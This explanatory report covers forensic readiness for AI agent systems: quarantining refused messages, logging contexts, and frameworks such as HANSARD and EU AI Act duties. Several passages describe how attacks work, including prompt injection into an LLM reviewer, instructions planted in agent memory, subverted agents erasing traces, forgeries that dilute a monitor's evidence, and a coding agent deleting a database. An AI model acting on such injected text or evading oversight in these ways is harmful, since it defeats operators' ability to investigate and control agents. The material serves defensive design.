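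In one example, the attacker sends two versions of each of four characters: "n" or "r", "i" or "o", "c" or "o", and "e" or "t". Some computers keep the version that arrives first and others keep the later one, and some packets may expire before they reach the receiver. The receiver might end up with "nice", or with "root", the name of the administrator account on many systems. The monitor could analyse every combination, but each ambiguous character doubles the number of possible readings, so 4 characters give 16 and 20 give more than a million.

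Handley and colleagues give two reasons why it is hard for the monitor to handle contradictory copies by simply raising an alarm. The alarm would show that an attack might be under way, but would not identify the attack. Real networks also carry a fair amount of strange but harmless traffic, which they call "crud", including contradictory copies of the same data.

Their solution is a traffic normaliser, a device that all incoming traffic passes through before it reaches the monitor and the receiver. If two copies of the same data differ, the normaliser can overwrite the later copy with the earlier one. In the example, both the monitor and the receiver then get "noct", and the attack fails. Handley and colleagues listed 73 such repairs, and their program performed 54 of them.

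Some repairs have side effects. Each packet has a limit on how many routers it may pass through, and raising a low limit ensures that the packet reaches the receiver. But this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets with deliberately low limits. Other ambiguities have no safe repair. The same TCP data can arrive as "robot" or "root", depending on a setting in the receiving program. The normaliser has no access to that setting, so it cannot determine which is correct.

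Normalisation protects the receiver even from attacks that nobody has identified. Handley and colleagues write that "we may miss an attack, but still thwart it". This trade-off suits a network under constant attack better than an organisation that needs to know whether one of its own agents is subverted, because normalisation removes the contradictory copies and the monitor receives only ordinary traffic. The attacker can also try something else.

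The normaliser could report its repairs, since in this design it already exchanges control information with the monitor. Reporting every repair would produce mostly noise. In a test on 100,000 packets from a research laboratory's internet connection, the normaliser made 112,308 changes, most of them routine adjustments such as raising router limits. Only 757 involved TCP, the protocol used in the "root" example. A count for each type of repair would take little space and could show a sudden rise in contradictory copies.

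Repair can be dangerous when software guesses at missing content. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut off a tool call in the middle of the number 12. The parser in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, completed the call with the number 1, which nobody had sent. A similar repair to a refund request could pay the wrong amount, and the log would contain a well-formed request for that amount. Correcting a misspelled parameter name carries less risk if the tool accepts only one similar name, but the original is still needed as a record of what the agent wrote.

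### Is there a case against keeping a private record?

The dangers described so far arise when software acts on an input or when the sender can learn something from the response. A private log entry avoids both dangers, provided that working software does not process it and the sender cannot detect it. The DTLS 1.3 standard makes the same distinction, since the passage that recommends silent discard also allows software to log the error.

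That standard makes logging optional, but it requires software to count the packets that fail authentication under each key, because each one could be a forgery attempt and enough attempts might eventually succeed. For the most common ciphers, the software should close the connection after 2³⁶ failures, about 69 billion. This limit protects the encryption and is far too high to serve as an alarm, but the same counter could trigger one much earlier. Such an alarm would easily catch a padding-oracle attack, which produces thousands of failures for every block of text.

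The best argument against keeping full copies is that an attacker can fill the storage. Storing 2³⁶ packets of 100 bytes each would take about 6.9 terabytes, while a counter needs 8 bytes. Handley and colleagues dealt with a similar attack, in which someone sends endless packet fragments that the normaliser has to hold until the rest arrive. They capped the memory for fragments and discarded the oldest when it was full. Discarding the oldest works for fragments but is risky for evidence, because an attacker could send junk until the system discarded the one revealing message. The shop could reserve space for each sender, keep the first few examples of each kind of failure, and count the rest.

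Logging also takes time, and if only some failures cause a log entry, an attacker could use the delay to work out which kind occurred. The shop can avoid this by responding before it writes the entry, or by doing the same work for every failure. A stored message could also attack the software that later reads it, or mislead a language model that reads it. This is a reason to isolate the message. A count or a fixed reason code does not carry the same risk.

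## How can a system refuse an input and still keep it as evidence?

A log entry about the order 82 message takes little storage and is fairly safe to keep, but operators can answer some questions only with a full copy. Engineers in other fields have built systems that refuse a message and keep either a log entry or a full copy, and agent operators can borrow from those designs.

### Packets that fail an integrity check

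IPsec is a family of standards for protecting internet traffic, and many corporate private networks use it. Its main format, the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP), can give each packet an integrity check value, which the sender computes from the packet with a secret key, much as an agent signs a message. *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Kent, 2005) requires the receiver to discard a packet whose value does not match, and classes the failure as an "auditable event". The log entry should include the arrival time, the source and destination addresses, the packet's sequence number, and an index number that identifies the keys and settings in use. The same rules apply to replayed packets and packets for unknown connections.

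A packet that fails the integrity check must not change the receiver's state. To reject repeats, the receiver keeps a window of recent sequence numbers, and it moves the window forward only after a packet passes the check. Otherwise an attacker could send one forged packet with a very high number, and the receiver would reject the genuine packets that followed as too old. The shop needs a similar rule for its message numbers, so that a forged refund request cannot use up the number of a real one.

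The standard's minimum log entry leaves out the packet itself, so it provides a recorded rejection rather than a quarantine. An investigator can see when failures began and which connection they affected, which is sometimes enough to suggest a cause. For example, some ESP connections use 64-bit sequence numbers but transmit only the lower half, and each end works out the upper half. If about 4.3 billion packets in a row go missing, the two ends have different values for the upper half and every later packet fails. The log would show that all packets on one connection suddenly began to fail. A few failures scattered among valid packets would suggest some other cause. But an investigator can't test the rejected packets against an old key if they weren't kept.

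Logging is also optional. If a system supports logging, Kent requires that an administrator be able to turn it off for ESP. Two receivers can therefore both comply with the standard and discard the same forged packet, while only one of them logs it.

### Email that fails authentication

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email. DMARC is a standard that lets the owner of an internet domain, such as a bank, publish how it wants other mail systems to treat messages that misuse its name. *DMARC* (Herr and Levine, 2026) is the current specification. The receiving system checks whether the message came from a server that the domain has authorised and whether it has a valid signature from the domain. The message passes if either check succeeds and the domain confirmed by that check matches the one in the "From" line.

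The domain owner can publish one of three preferences for messages that fail. "None" expresses no preference, "quarantine" means the owner considers the message suspicious but possibly valid, and "reject" means the owner considers the failure a clear sign of misuse. The owner can ask for reports whichever preference they publish. Aggregate reports summarise the mail that used the domain's name, and receivers should send them at least once a day. Failure reports describe individual messages and sometimes include the whole text.

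An owner who publishes "none" still gets reports, and can use them to see what a stricter policy would block. This is useful because the messages that fail include legitimate mail as well as forgeries. A mailing list, for example, sends its members' messages from its own server and often alters them, so a genuine message can fail both checks. If the receiver rejects it, the list's software may treat the subscriber's address as no longer working and remove the subscriber. Herr and Levine therefore tell owners whose users might post to mailing lists to spend at least a month on "none", then just as long on "quarantine", before they consider "reject". They also tell receivers never to reject a message solely because the owner published "reject", and to treat it as if the policy were "quarantine" when they have no other information.

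They admit that few receivers follow this advice. Mailing lists have adapted by rewriting the "From" line, sometimes replacing the author's address with the list's own. Strict rejection has led honest senders to remove information that identified the author. If a strict filter kept blocking their agents' messages, developers might similarly strip out whatever field caused the failures.

Mail systems commonly put quarantined messages in a spam folder, where the recipient can still open them. That would be dangerous for the shop, because the payments agent might read the order 82 message and pay the refund. Quarantined messages between agents have to be stored where the intended recipient can't read them.

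The order of the checks also affects what the reports include. Some mail servers check the sending server's address first and refuse the connection before the message arrives. These refusals never appear in aggregate reports, because the receiver has not yet learned which domain is in the "From" line. Similarly, the shop would have no copy of a message if a firewall or proxy rejected it before it reached the software that keeps copies.

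### Queues for messages that a program cannot process

Business programs often exchange messages through queues, and some messages are unusable. Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Invalid Message Channel* recommends moving such a message to a separate channel, where an error handler can diagnose it without disturbing normal traffic. Cloud companies sell a version of this called a dead-letter queue. According to Microsoft's *Service Bus dead-letter queues*, a program can use one to reject messages that are malformed or fail authentication, and can attach a reason and a description to each. Messages can enter the dead-letter queue only through a special operation on the main queue.

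A dead-letter queue is close to what the shop needs, but it exists mainly so that people can fix messages and resend them. In Microsoft's product, an operator can edit a stored message before resending it, and a program can delete a message by reading it. A quarantine should block both the editing and the deletion. If the refund on order 82 turns out to be genuine, the customer-service agent can issue a fresh request without changing the stored copy.

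Retries are another difference. By default, Microsoft's service makes up to 10 attempts to deliver a message before setting it aside. If a message crashes the program that reads it, an attacker could cause 10 crashes by sending it once. Retrying makes sense when a network is unreliable, but it can't fix a bad signature, so the shop should set a message with a bad signature aside after the first attempt.

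### Building a quarantine for agent messages

Suppose the shop puts a gateway in front of the payments agent. The gateway copies each incoming message as raw bytes before any software parses it, because a parser may repair or drop the part that matters. If the connection is encrypted, the gateway makes the copy just after decryption, so investigators do not need the connection's keys later. It holds the copy in memory while the checks run, and writes it to the quarantine if any check fails. The copying and the parser should run as separate programs. Otherwise, a parser crash could destroy the copy of the message that caused it, which is the kind of message an investigator would most like to have.

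The gateway then computes a SHA-256 fingerprint of the bytes and records the time from its own clock, since a sender can write any time in the message. It stores the fingerprint in the main log, which is a hash chain kept apart from the quarantine. Anyone who later alters the stored message would have to alter the log as well to hide the change. The fingerprint also identifies exact duplicates, so if the same message arrives a thousand times, the shop can store it once and keep a count.

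Next, the gateway records how the message arrived and which checks it failed. The entry for order 82 might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 412 bytes, unaltered | Sender |
| Claimed sender | Customer-service agent | Sender |
| Claimed time | 14:02:07 | Sender |
| Arrival time | 14:02:09 | Gateway |
| Connection | Shared address that any program on the shop's network can reach | Gateway |
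| Failed check | Signature does not match under the current key | Gateway |
| Other checks | Format valid, message number not used before | Gateway |
| Software version | Checker 3.2 | Gateway |

An investigator can use the last column to see which entries an attacker could have invented. The software version matters because a faulty update to the checker can make thousands of valid messages fail at once. To fill in the row of other checks, the gateway has to keep examining a message after its signature fails. This exposes more code to hostile input, so an isolated program that cannot reach the payment system should do it.

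The gateway has permission only to add entries to the quarantine, and agents have no access to the quarantine. A subverted agent with write access could delete the traces of its own mistakes, and even read access would let it learn which of its attempts the shop had noticed. The gateway should also run on a different machine from the agents, or at least under a different account, because an agent with a command line might otherwise alter the gateway.

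Some anomalies cannot be quarantined. A missing message leaves nothing to copy, so the gateway can only record the gap in the numbering. If forty refunds with valid signatures have already gone through, the ordinary records have to serve as the evidence.

### Can stored text attack the system that stores it?

In December 2021, a flaw that became known as Log4Shell made writing text to a log dangerous on a very large scale. Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write their logs, looked for special expressions in the text and replaced them with values fetched from elsewhere, including from other servers. *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021) announced that in versions up to 2.14.1, an attacker who controlled part of a log message could use this feature to make the program load code from a server and run it. The attacker could put such an expression in a field that the program was likely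 to log, such as a username.

Developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, according to the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. The first fix was incomplete for some unusual configurations, and the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* told users to install a further update, released on 13 December. The board later found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than experts had predicted, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that one federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report* says the board expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

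Log4Shell is a serious objection to keeping hostile input, whether as full copies or as short log entries, since even a short entry contains text an attacker chose if it includes the claimed sender's name. But the harm came from a library that interpreted the text it was supposed to store. The gateway can avoid this by treating messages as plain bytes and never passing them through software that formats or expands text. In the main log, it can write only its own values, such as the arrival time, a reason code from a fixed list, and the fingerprint.

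A stored message can still do harm when someone opens it. Many failed emails contain malicious links or attachments, so *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Failure Reporting* (Jones and Vesely, 2026) suggests changing "http" to "hxxp" so that nobody follows a link by accident, removing attachments, and examining reports in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do little damage. The shop can do the same, as long as it changes only the reviewer's copy and keeps the original intact.

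If the reviewer is a language model, a stored message might instruct it to classify the message as harmless, or to e-mail the contents of the quarantine to someone. The shop can prevent the e-mail by giving the model no tools and accepting only an answer from a fixed list of categories. A message could still cause the model to choose the wrong category. The shop can therefore use the model's answers to decide what people read first, but it should not let the model delete items or close cases. People should also read a random sample of the items that the model classified as harmless.

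### Storage is cheap and review is not

Suppose a larger company runs 1,000 agents, each of which sends 10,000 messages a day, and 0.5% of the messages are malformed. These are illustrative numbers, like the ones below. The quarantine receives

1,000 × 10,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 messages a day

If a system rejects 50,000 inputs a day at 10 kilobytes each, storing them takes about 500 megabytes a day. Keeping them for ninety days takes 45 gigabytes, which would cost about 90 cents a month at 2 cents per gigabyte.

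Reading the day's 50,000 malformed messages at one minute each would take 833 hours, a day's work for about 104 people. Reading a small random sample does not help much. Suppose one of the 1,000 agents is subverted and 2% of its messages are malformed, as in the earlier example. It contributes about 200 of the day's malformed messages, so someone who read 100 at random would have a one-in-three chance of seeing any from that agent.

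Counts are much more useful for deciding which agents to investigate. An honest agent produces about 50 malformed messages a day and, if errors are independent, would hardly ever exceed 80, so the subverted agent's 200 would stand out on the first day. But most of the agents with the highest counts will be honest ones with faulty tools, which a reviewer can often recognise from a handful of stored messages. Reading five messages from each of the 20 agents with the highest counts takes less than two hours. The company also needs alerts for rarer signs, such as a revoked key, in case an attacker keeps malformed messages at the honest rate.

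### What if an attacker floods the quarantine?

Email systems already have to handle floods of messages that fail their checks. Jones and Vesely describe an attacker who sends many messages in a victim's name, all of which fail authentication, so that mail systems around the world bombard the victim with failure reports. They require mail systems to limit how fast they send reports, and encourage them to combine similar failures into one report. They write that the reports are meant to "report different failure conditions" rather than count every failure.

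An agent operator should do both, but keep an exact count as well. For the contents, the company could divide the quarantine by connection and by type of failure, and keep at most 50 messages a day in each division. With 1,000 connections and 20 types of failure, the daily maximum is

1,000 × 20 × 50 = 1,000,000 messages

or 10 gigabytes at the usual size. An attacker can make messages larger, so a size limit is necessary too. If it is 256 kilobytes, the standard limit in Microsoft's service, an attacker who controls one connection can use at most 256 megabytes a day, and none of it comes from the space reserved for other connections.

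The divisions must not depend on anything the sender writes. If the company divided the space by claimed sender, an attacker could put the customer-service agent's name on a flood of junk and use up that agent's share.

Within each division, the gateway could keep the first 25 messages and a random sample of 25 from the rest, even if the total number is unknown in advance. The sample starts with the next 25 messages. After that, the nth message since the sample began replaces a randomly chosen message in the sample with probability 25/n. At any moment, every message since the sample began is equally likely to be in it. Keeping the earliest messages preserves the start of an attack, and the random sample prevents an attacker from filling all 50 places with harmless errors before the real attempt.

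If an attacker hides one revealing message in a flood of a million others that fail the same check on the same connection, sampling has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of keeping it. But the flood would be obvious from the count, and the company could still keep the 32-byte fingerprint of every message, which takes 32 megabytes for a million messages. If investigators later find a suspicious message in another system's records, they can compute its fingerprint and check whether the gateway refused it.

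### Who can read it, and for how long?

Rejected messages can contain private information. Jones and Vesely warn that failure reports may expose business plans or notices of dismissal, and that even a broken calendar invitation can leak a private conversation. Many large email providers therefore limit failure reports or do not send them, and rely on aggregate counts. Others remove so much from the reports that the reports can become less useful, as Herr and Levine acknowledge.

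The shop's problem is easier because it doesn't need to send its rejected messages to another organisation. It can encrypt the originals, give most reviewers a copy without customers' names and addresses, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens an original. It should also log each time someone opens one. Deleting the personal details from the original would be a mistake, because the signature covers the whole message and nobody could check the signature afterwards.

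A system must eventually delete old items, both to protect privacy and to limit what a thief could steal, but the timing can easily go wrong. In one type of Amazon queue, the expiry clock starts when a message first arrives, and moving the message to the dead-letter queue does not restart it. AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* gives the example of a message that spends one day in the main queue. A dead-letter queue with a four-day limit would delete that message after three days, and a message that had already waited four days would have no time left. Microsoft's dead-letter queue has the opposite problem because it keeps everything until someone removes it.

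The shop might keep contents for 90 days after refusal, subject to any period the law sets, and suspend deletion when an investigation begins. It can keep the counts, fingerprints and reason codes much longer. At 200 bytes per message, even the larger company's 50,000 daily entries take up less than 4 gigabytes a year. If the shop discovered an intrusion after six months, it would have lost the contents but could still find out when the failures began.

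### What an unauthenticated message can prove

The order 82 message shows that something is wrong, because a working system would not deliver a request whose signature does not match, but it does not show who sent the request. The customer-service agent's name is only text in a field, and the message came through an address that any program on the shop's network can reach. Kent's standard likewise refers to the "purported sender" of a bad packet.

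A full copy of a rejected message can help narrow down what went wrong. Suppose the customer-service agent's records contain a request for 80 dollars on order 82, while the message that arrived is for 180. The shop can test the signature it received against the 80-dollar version. If it matches, someone with the agent's key signed a request for 80 dollars, and the amount changed afterwards. An attacker on the network or a faulty proxy could have changed it. The agent itself could also have signed one amount and sent another to make it look as if someone had tampered with the message.

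If the signature matches a revoked key, someone who held that key signed this exact message, perhaps before the shop revoked the key. If the signature matches no known key, the shop learns little.

An attacker can also plant evidence. Sending messages with bad signatures in an honest agent's name might persuade the shop to shut that agent down, or distract reviewers from something else. The effect on a monitor is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, a subverted agent sends 20 malformed messages per 1,000 and an honest one 5, a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose that outsiders add 100 forgeries in the agent's name for every 1,000 messages it sends, whether or not it is subverted. The ratio becomes

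(100 + 20) / (100 + 5) ≈ 1.14

so each bad message is now very weak evidence about the agent. A monitor that ignored the possibility of forgery would still use a ratio of 4, and five forged messages would make an honest agent look more likely subverted than not.

The best protection against forged messages is to count failures by connection, not by the name in the message. If each agent has to log in to its own connection, an outsider's forgeries on the shared address don't count against that agent. A bad message on the agent's own connection is much stronger evidence, though a thief with the agent's login could still have sent it. If someone slipped a false item into the quarantine after an incident, the main log would have no fingerprint for it from the time it supposedly arrived.

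Because planting a message is easy, the shop should not let one unauthenticated message automatically stop the agent it names. Otherwise anyone who could reach the shared address could switch off any agent in the shop. The shop can still compare the message with the customer-service agent's own records, and replace the agent's key if there is reason to think someone stole it.

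## What does forensic readiness require of an organisation that runs AI agents?

To investigate the order 82 message, the shop needs the customer-service agent's records, and it must have started keeping them before it had any reason to suspect that agent. Forensic readiness means preparing so that usable evidence exists when someone has to investigate an incident. A quarantine for refused messages is part of that preparation. The shop also has to record what its agents did with the messages they accepted, and decide how long to keep those records.

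### Where the idea comes from

*Forensic Readiness* (Tan, 2001) aimed to collect as much credible evidence as possible and to make investigations cheaper. Tan had judged a contest in which 13 participants analysed disk copies from a computer that intruders had broken into. The participants took 40 hours on average to work out what the intruders had done in about two hours. Tan estimated that a single lead, such as the time of an intrusion alarm, could halve an 80-hour search.

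Tan advised organisations to send logs to a separate machine that an intruder on the first cannot alter, and to synchronise their clocks so that investigators can match records from different systems. Tan wrote that "in the short-term, no messages should be thrown away", including those that seem meaningless, because any might matter in a later incident. Staff can filter such messages out of their daily reports and move the originals to offline storage. Tan recommended logging all failures but let each organisation decide which successes to log, since logging everything produces "an unmanageable mess".

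Robert Rowlingson's *A Ten Step Process for Forensic Readiness* (2004) turned the idea into a management plan. An organisation first decides which kinds of incident would require evidence, finds out what its systems already record, and works out what else it needs to record. It then arranges lawful collection and secure storage, and focuses its monitoring on major incidents. The last four steps are deciding when a suspicion justifies a formal investigation, training staff, documenting the case, and getting legal review.

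Planning data collection around likely incidents keeps costs down, because the organisation collects only what an investigation would use. But it works less well for anomalous inputs, whose importance may become clear only later. A reasonable compromise is to keep a broad record for a short time and a narrow one for much longer.

### Handling evidence

A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) tells investigators to document who found and collected each item, where and when they did so, who examined it, how it was stored, and how it passed from one person to another.

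For the order 82 message, the chain begins when the gateway stores the message and its fingerprint. If a reviewer opens the case three weeks later, they copy the message, recompute the fingerprint, and record the time and whether the two fingerprints match. They then work only on the copy, because opening a file can change its access time.

Investigators also collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. For an ordinary computer, Brezinski and Killalea start with the small amounts of data held in the processor, then move to main memory, temporary files, disks, logs on other machines, and finally archives. They warn against shutting a machine down before collecting the evidence, since this erases its memory. Even disconnecting it from the network can trigger a hidden program that wipes the evidence.

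Stopping an AI agent can cause the same kind of loss. If an operator restarts the payments agent at the first sign of trouble, the agent's software may discard the text that caused it. The shop can avoid this by storing the text the agent sends to its language model on every call.

### The missing logs in the Storm-0558 inquiry

In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a China-based hacking group it calls Storm-0558 had obtained a Microsoft signing key. The group used the key to forge login tokens, which prove that a user has signed in, and so gained access to customers' email. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's business email also accepted tokens signed with it because developers had wrongly assumed that a software library checked which accounts a key was valid for.

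Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes how the group probably got the key. In April 2021 a signing system crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory. Such snapshots should leave out secret keys, but a timing fault let the key in. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network for debugging, and the group later broke into the account of an engineer who had access to it. Microsoft could not confirm the theft. It wrote that, because of its retention policies, "we don't have logs with specific evidence of this exfiltration".

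In March 2024 Microsoft corrected the explanation, saying it had not found any snapshot containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that staff mistakes had let the key out of the secure network and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account, but the evidence for the crash was now much weaker.

Microsoft had meanwhile fixed the faults described in its first account, but could not confirm that the group had used them. If the group got the key by another route, that route may still have been open. A list of the files that left the secure network and the accounts that opened them might have shown which route the group used, and would have taken little space. Microsoft would have needed to keep the list for a long time, though, because more than two years passed between the crash and the disclosure. SecurityWeek also reported intense criticism of Microsoft for charging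 customers extra for the log data they needed to investigate attacks.

### What an investigator needs to know about an agent

Suppose the shop discovers that five weeks ago its payments agent refunded 180 dollars on order 90 without anyone's approval. The bank's records show that the money moved, but to find out why, an investigator needs several kinds of record from the agent and the software around it.

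The most important record is the exact context, meaning all the text that the language model received for that call. It includes the shop's standing instructions, earlier messages, documents the software looked up, and results from other tools. If someone hid an instruction in a product review that the agent read, the instruction would appear in the context but not in a log of only the customer's messages.

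The investigator also needs the model's raw output, before any software parsed or repaired it. Each tool call must be recorded both as the agent wrote it and as the tool received it, because software sometimes changes a call on the way, as Yang and colleagues found. The record should also include the tool's result.

Many agents save notes between sessions, and an attacker can plant an instruction in these notes weeks before it takes effect. The shop therefore needs to keep old versions of the agent's memory, with the time of each change and what the agent had read just before it. It also needs a record of which versions of the model, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the policy rules and the checking software were in use at the time. Otherwise the investigator may test today's system and wrongly conclude that the refund could not have happened.

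The record should show which credentials the payments agent held, what refund limit applied, and who had authorised it to act, because an agent can only do damage within the access it has. Refused inputs can also reveal the attempts that came before a success. Three failed requests for 180 dollars on order 90, each in a slightly different format, would suggest that someone was looking for a version the system would accept.

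An organisation can have many logs and still be unable to answer a particular question. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, calls the assumption that logs are sufficient because they exist the "container fallacy". For example, a firewall log may show that the firewall allowed a command through, but not what the command did to the database behind it. Solozobov discusses three incidents in which coding agents took destructive actions, including one in July 2025 when an agent from the company Replit deleted a database. Each action was well documented, but no single record showed under what rules anyone had authorised it.

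Solozobov's method checks, one question at a time, whether the records contain each kind of information needed to answer it, such as who acted, on whose authority, and under which policy. In a trial on 140 synthetic scenarios and the three incidents, the reconstructions were between 53.6% and 100% complete. Solozobov presents this as a test of whether the software works, so it is not evidence that the method helps real investigators. The shop can still use the idea as a drill, by picking an ordinary refund from last month and checking whether its staff can explain who authorised it and what the agent had read.

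### The cost of storing every context

Recording the full context of every call sounds expensive, but storage is a small part of the cost. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each making 200 model calls a day with an average context of 200 kilobytes. These are invented numbers. The contexts take up

1,000 × 200 × 200 kilobytes = 40 gigabytes a day

or 3.6 terabytes over 90 days. At 2 cents per gigabyte, this costs about 72 dollars a month.

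The company can reduce this a lot, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each step adds a kilobytes of new text, the contexts of a task with n steps add up to

a + 2a + … + na = a × n(n + 1)/2

A 20-step task therefore takes 210a kilobytes to store in full. If the software stores each piece of text only once, it takes 20a kilobytes, plus a short list of fingerprints showing which pieces each context contained and in what order. This saves about 90% and still lets an investigator rebuild every context exactly, as long as the software keeps any text it later shortens or removes from the conversation.

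### Which evidence about an AI system disappears first?

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes an order of volatility for AI systems. Its nine layers start with the evidence that disappears fastest.

| Layer | Can an investigator recover it afterwards? |
|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the chips that run the model | Rarely, and usually only with instruments installed beforehand |
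| 2. The full context sent to the model | Only if software logged or intercepted it |
| 3. Messages and tool calls in transit | Only if a proxy or network recorder was running |
| 4. Main memory of the server that runs the agent | In principle, but current tools do not handle it well |
| 5. Logs of requests and responses | Usually, if someone had turned logging on |
| 6. Documents that the agent can search | Yes, but the collection keeps changing |
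| 7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its memory | Yes, if the agent's software saves them |
| 8. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Yes, for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and the history of the model | Yes, but usually only for the developer |

Investigators examining a conventional computer use the order to decide what to collect first. In an AI system, the top three layers are normally gone before investigators arrive, so the order is more useful as a guide to what the operator should record in advance.

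There is no separate layer for refused inputs. The order 82 message would have counted as a message in transit, which is in the third most volatile layer, if the shop's gateway had not kept it. An accepted message is more likely to survive, because its text also passes into the agent's context, logs and memory.

The ranking is a proposal based on general reasoning, and some systems will differ from it. For example, an agent that rewrites its memory file every few minutes could lose an old version long before the request logs expire, even though the table ranks agent memory as more stable.

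### Who can get at the evidence?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise their process model around three levels of access to the system under investigation. A white-box investigator has the model's weights and training data, as the company that built the model usually does. A grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts, document stores and tool calls of a working system, but not the model. A black-box investigator, such as an outside regulator, may have only inputs and outputs. Real cases often don't fit these levels exactly. For example, an investigator may have the weights but not the training data.

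In the hypothetical running example, a financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model, and the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer traces the behaviour with high confidence to harmful examples in the training data. The firm can show that its document store does not explain the behaviour and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but can't identify the cause, partly because the developer has since updated the model.

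Like the firm, the shop runs agents on a model it does not own, so the evidence most likely to explain a failure may belong to the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable link between a particular action and the exact model, settings and documents behind it. Without this link, investigators cannot be sure they are examining the model that caused the harm. The shop can request a fixed version of the model and log the version name the developer returns, but it has to trust that the name is accurate.

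Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not evaluated their process model on a body of real investigations, and they call it "a first scaffold, not a validated standard."

### HANSARD and graded findings

In a system of several agents, the agents under suspicion may have written much of the evidence and may know that someone will examine it later. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture for this situation, including cases where different organisations run the agents.

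Before the system starts work, its operator signs and publishes a readiness profile. The profile states which channels the operator will record, which it knows it will not, and how long it will keep the records. An investigator can then tell evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

Programs outside the agents' control record five kinds of event: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory changes, and task delegation. The record also includes an agent's explanation of its own reasoning, but this does not count as evidence of what caused an action.

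To look for causes, HANSARD would replay the recorded events with an agent or event removed. The effect of removing X is

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm | X removed)

where P(harm) is the probability that the harm occurs in a replay with nothing removed, normally close to 1. Because language models do not always give the same output, investigators would run many replays. Suppose the fraudulent refund still happens in 30 of 100 replays without the payments agent. The estimated effect is then about 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.61 to 0.79. HANSARD accepts something as a cause only if the lower end of the interval exceeds a threshold that the investigators state with their finding.

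This simple test fails when agents can replace each other. Suppose agent A paid the refund, but agent B would have paid it if A had not. Removing either agent alone does not prevent the payment, so both effects are 0. Sardianos and colleagues call it "attribution laundering" when someone spreads a harmful act across interchangeable agents. They solve this by holding B to what it actually did, which was nothing, and removing A again. The payment is then not made, so A counts as a cause.

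They also propose a measure of how much the harm depended on the combination of agents:

ρ = (v(all agents removed) − sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all agents removed)

In the example, ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the refund had instead required approval from both agents, removing either one would have prevented it, and ρ would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1. A value near 1 can indicate attribution laundering, but a system that has a backup agent for ordinary reasons could also produce it.

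HANSARD limits what investigators may claim according to the evidence they have.

| Tier | Evidence | What investigators may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story pieced together from the trace | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one recording program, with proof that it is unaltered and complete for the channels covered | What the record contains |
| E2 | The same, plus replays | What caused the harm |
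| E3 | The same, plus independent records from another organisation | Which person or organisation was behind it |

An operator that has not set up sealed recording cannot get beyond E0, however good its investigators are. By this standard, Microsoft's explanation of the Storm-0558 theft would be a hypothesis, and Microsoft also calls it one. The tiers are stricter than many courts, which accept ordinary business logs as evidence.

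The shop could aim for E1 with its own gateway. E2 would depend on the developer keeping the old model available, because Sardianos and colleagues say investigators should not claim this tier if the model may have changed in ways that make replays unreliable. The payment company's records might supply the independent evidence for E3, if that company had agreed in advance to keep them in a compatible form.

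Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system". They have not tested it and do not know whether a busy system could handle recording at all five points. The readiness profile is the part an operator could adopt most easily now, since even a plain list of what it does and does not record would help an investigator.

### How long does EU law require operators to keep logs?

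The EU's AI Act has four provisions on records and incidents for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and some that are part of regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably would not, in which case the Act sets no minimum period for its logs.

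| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 19 | The provider, usually the company that developed the system, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
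| Article 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were slow to be prepared. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendment postponed the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets most of the duties for them. Article 73 is in a different part, which took effect with the rest of the Act in August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the definition applies. The European Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in September 2025, and the Forum noted after the amendment that no final version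 had appeared.

The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment also clarified a grace period for existing systems. A high-risk system on the market before the new dates generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

Article 73 could keep an operator from repairing a faulty agent quickly. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The deployer must also report a serious incident to the provider and the authorities, and it takes over the provider's reporting duty if it cannot reach the provider.

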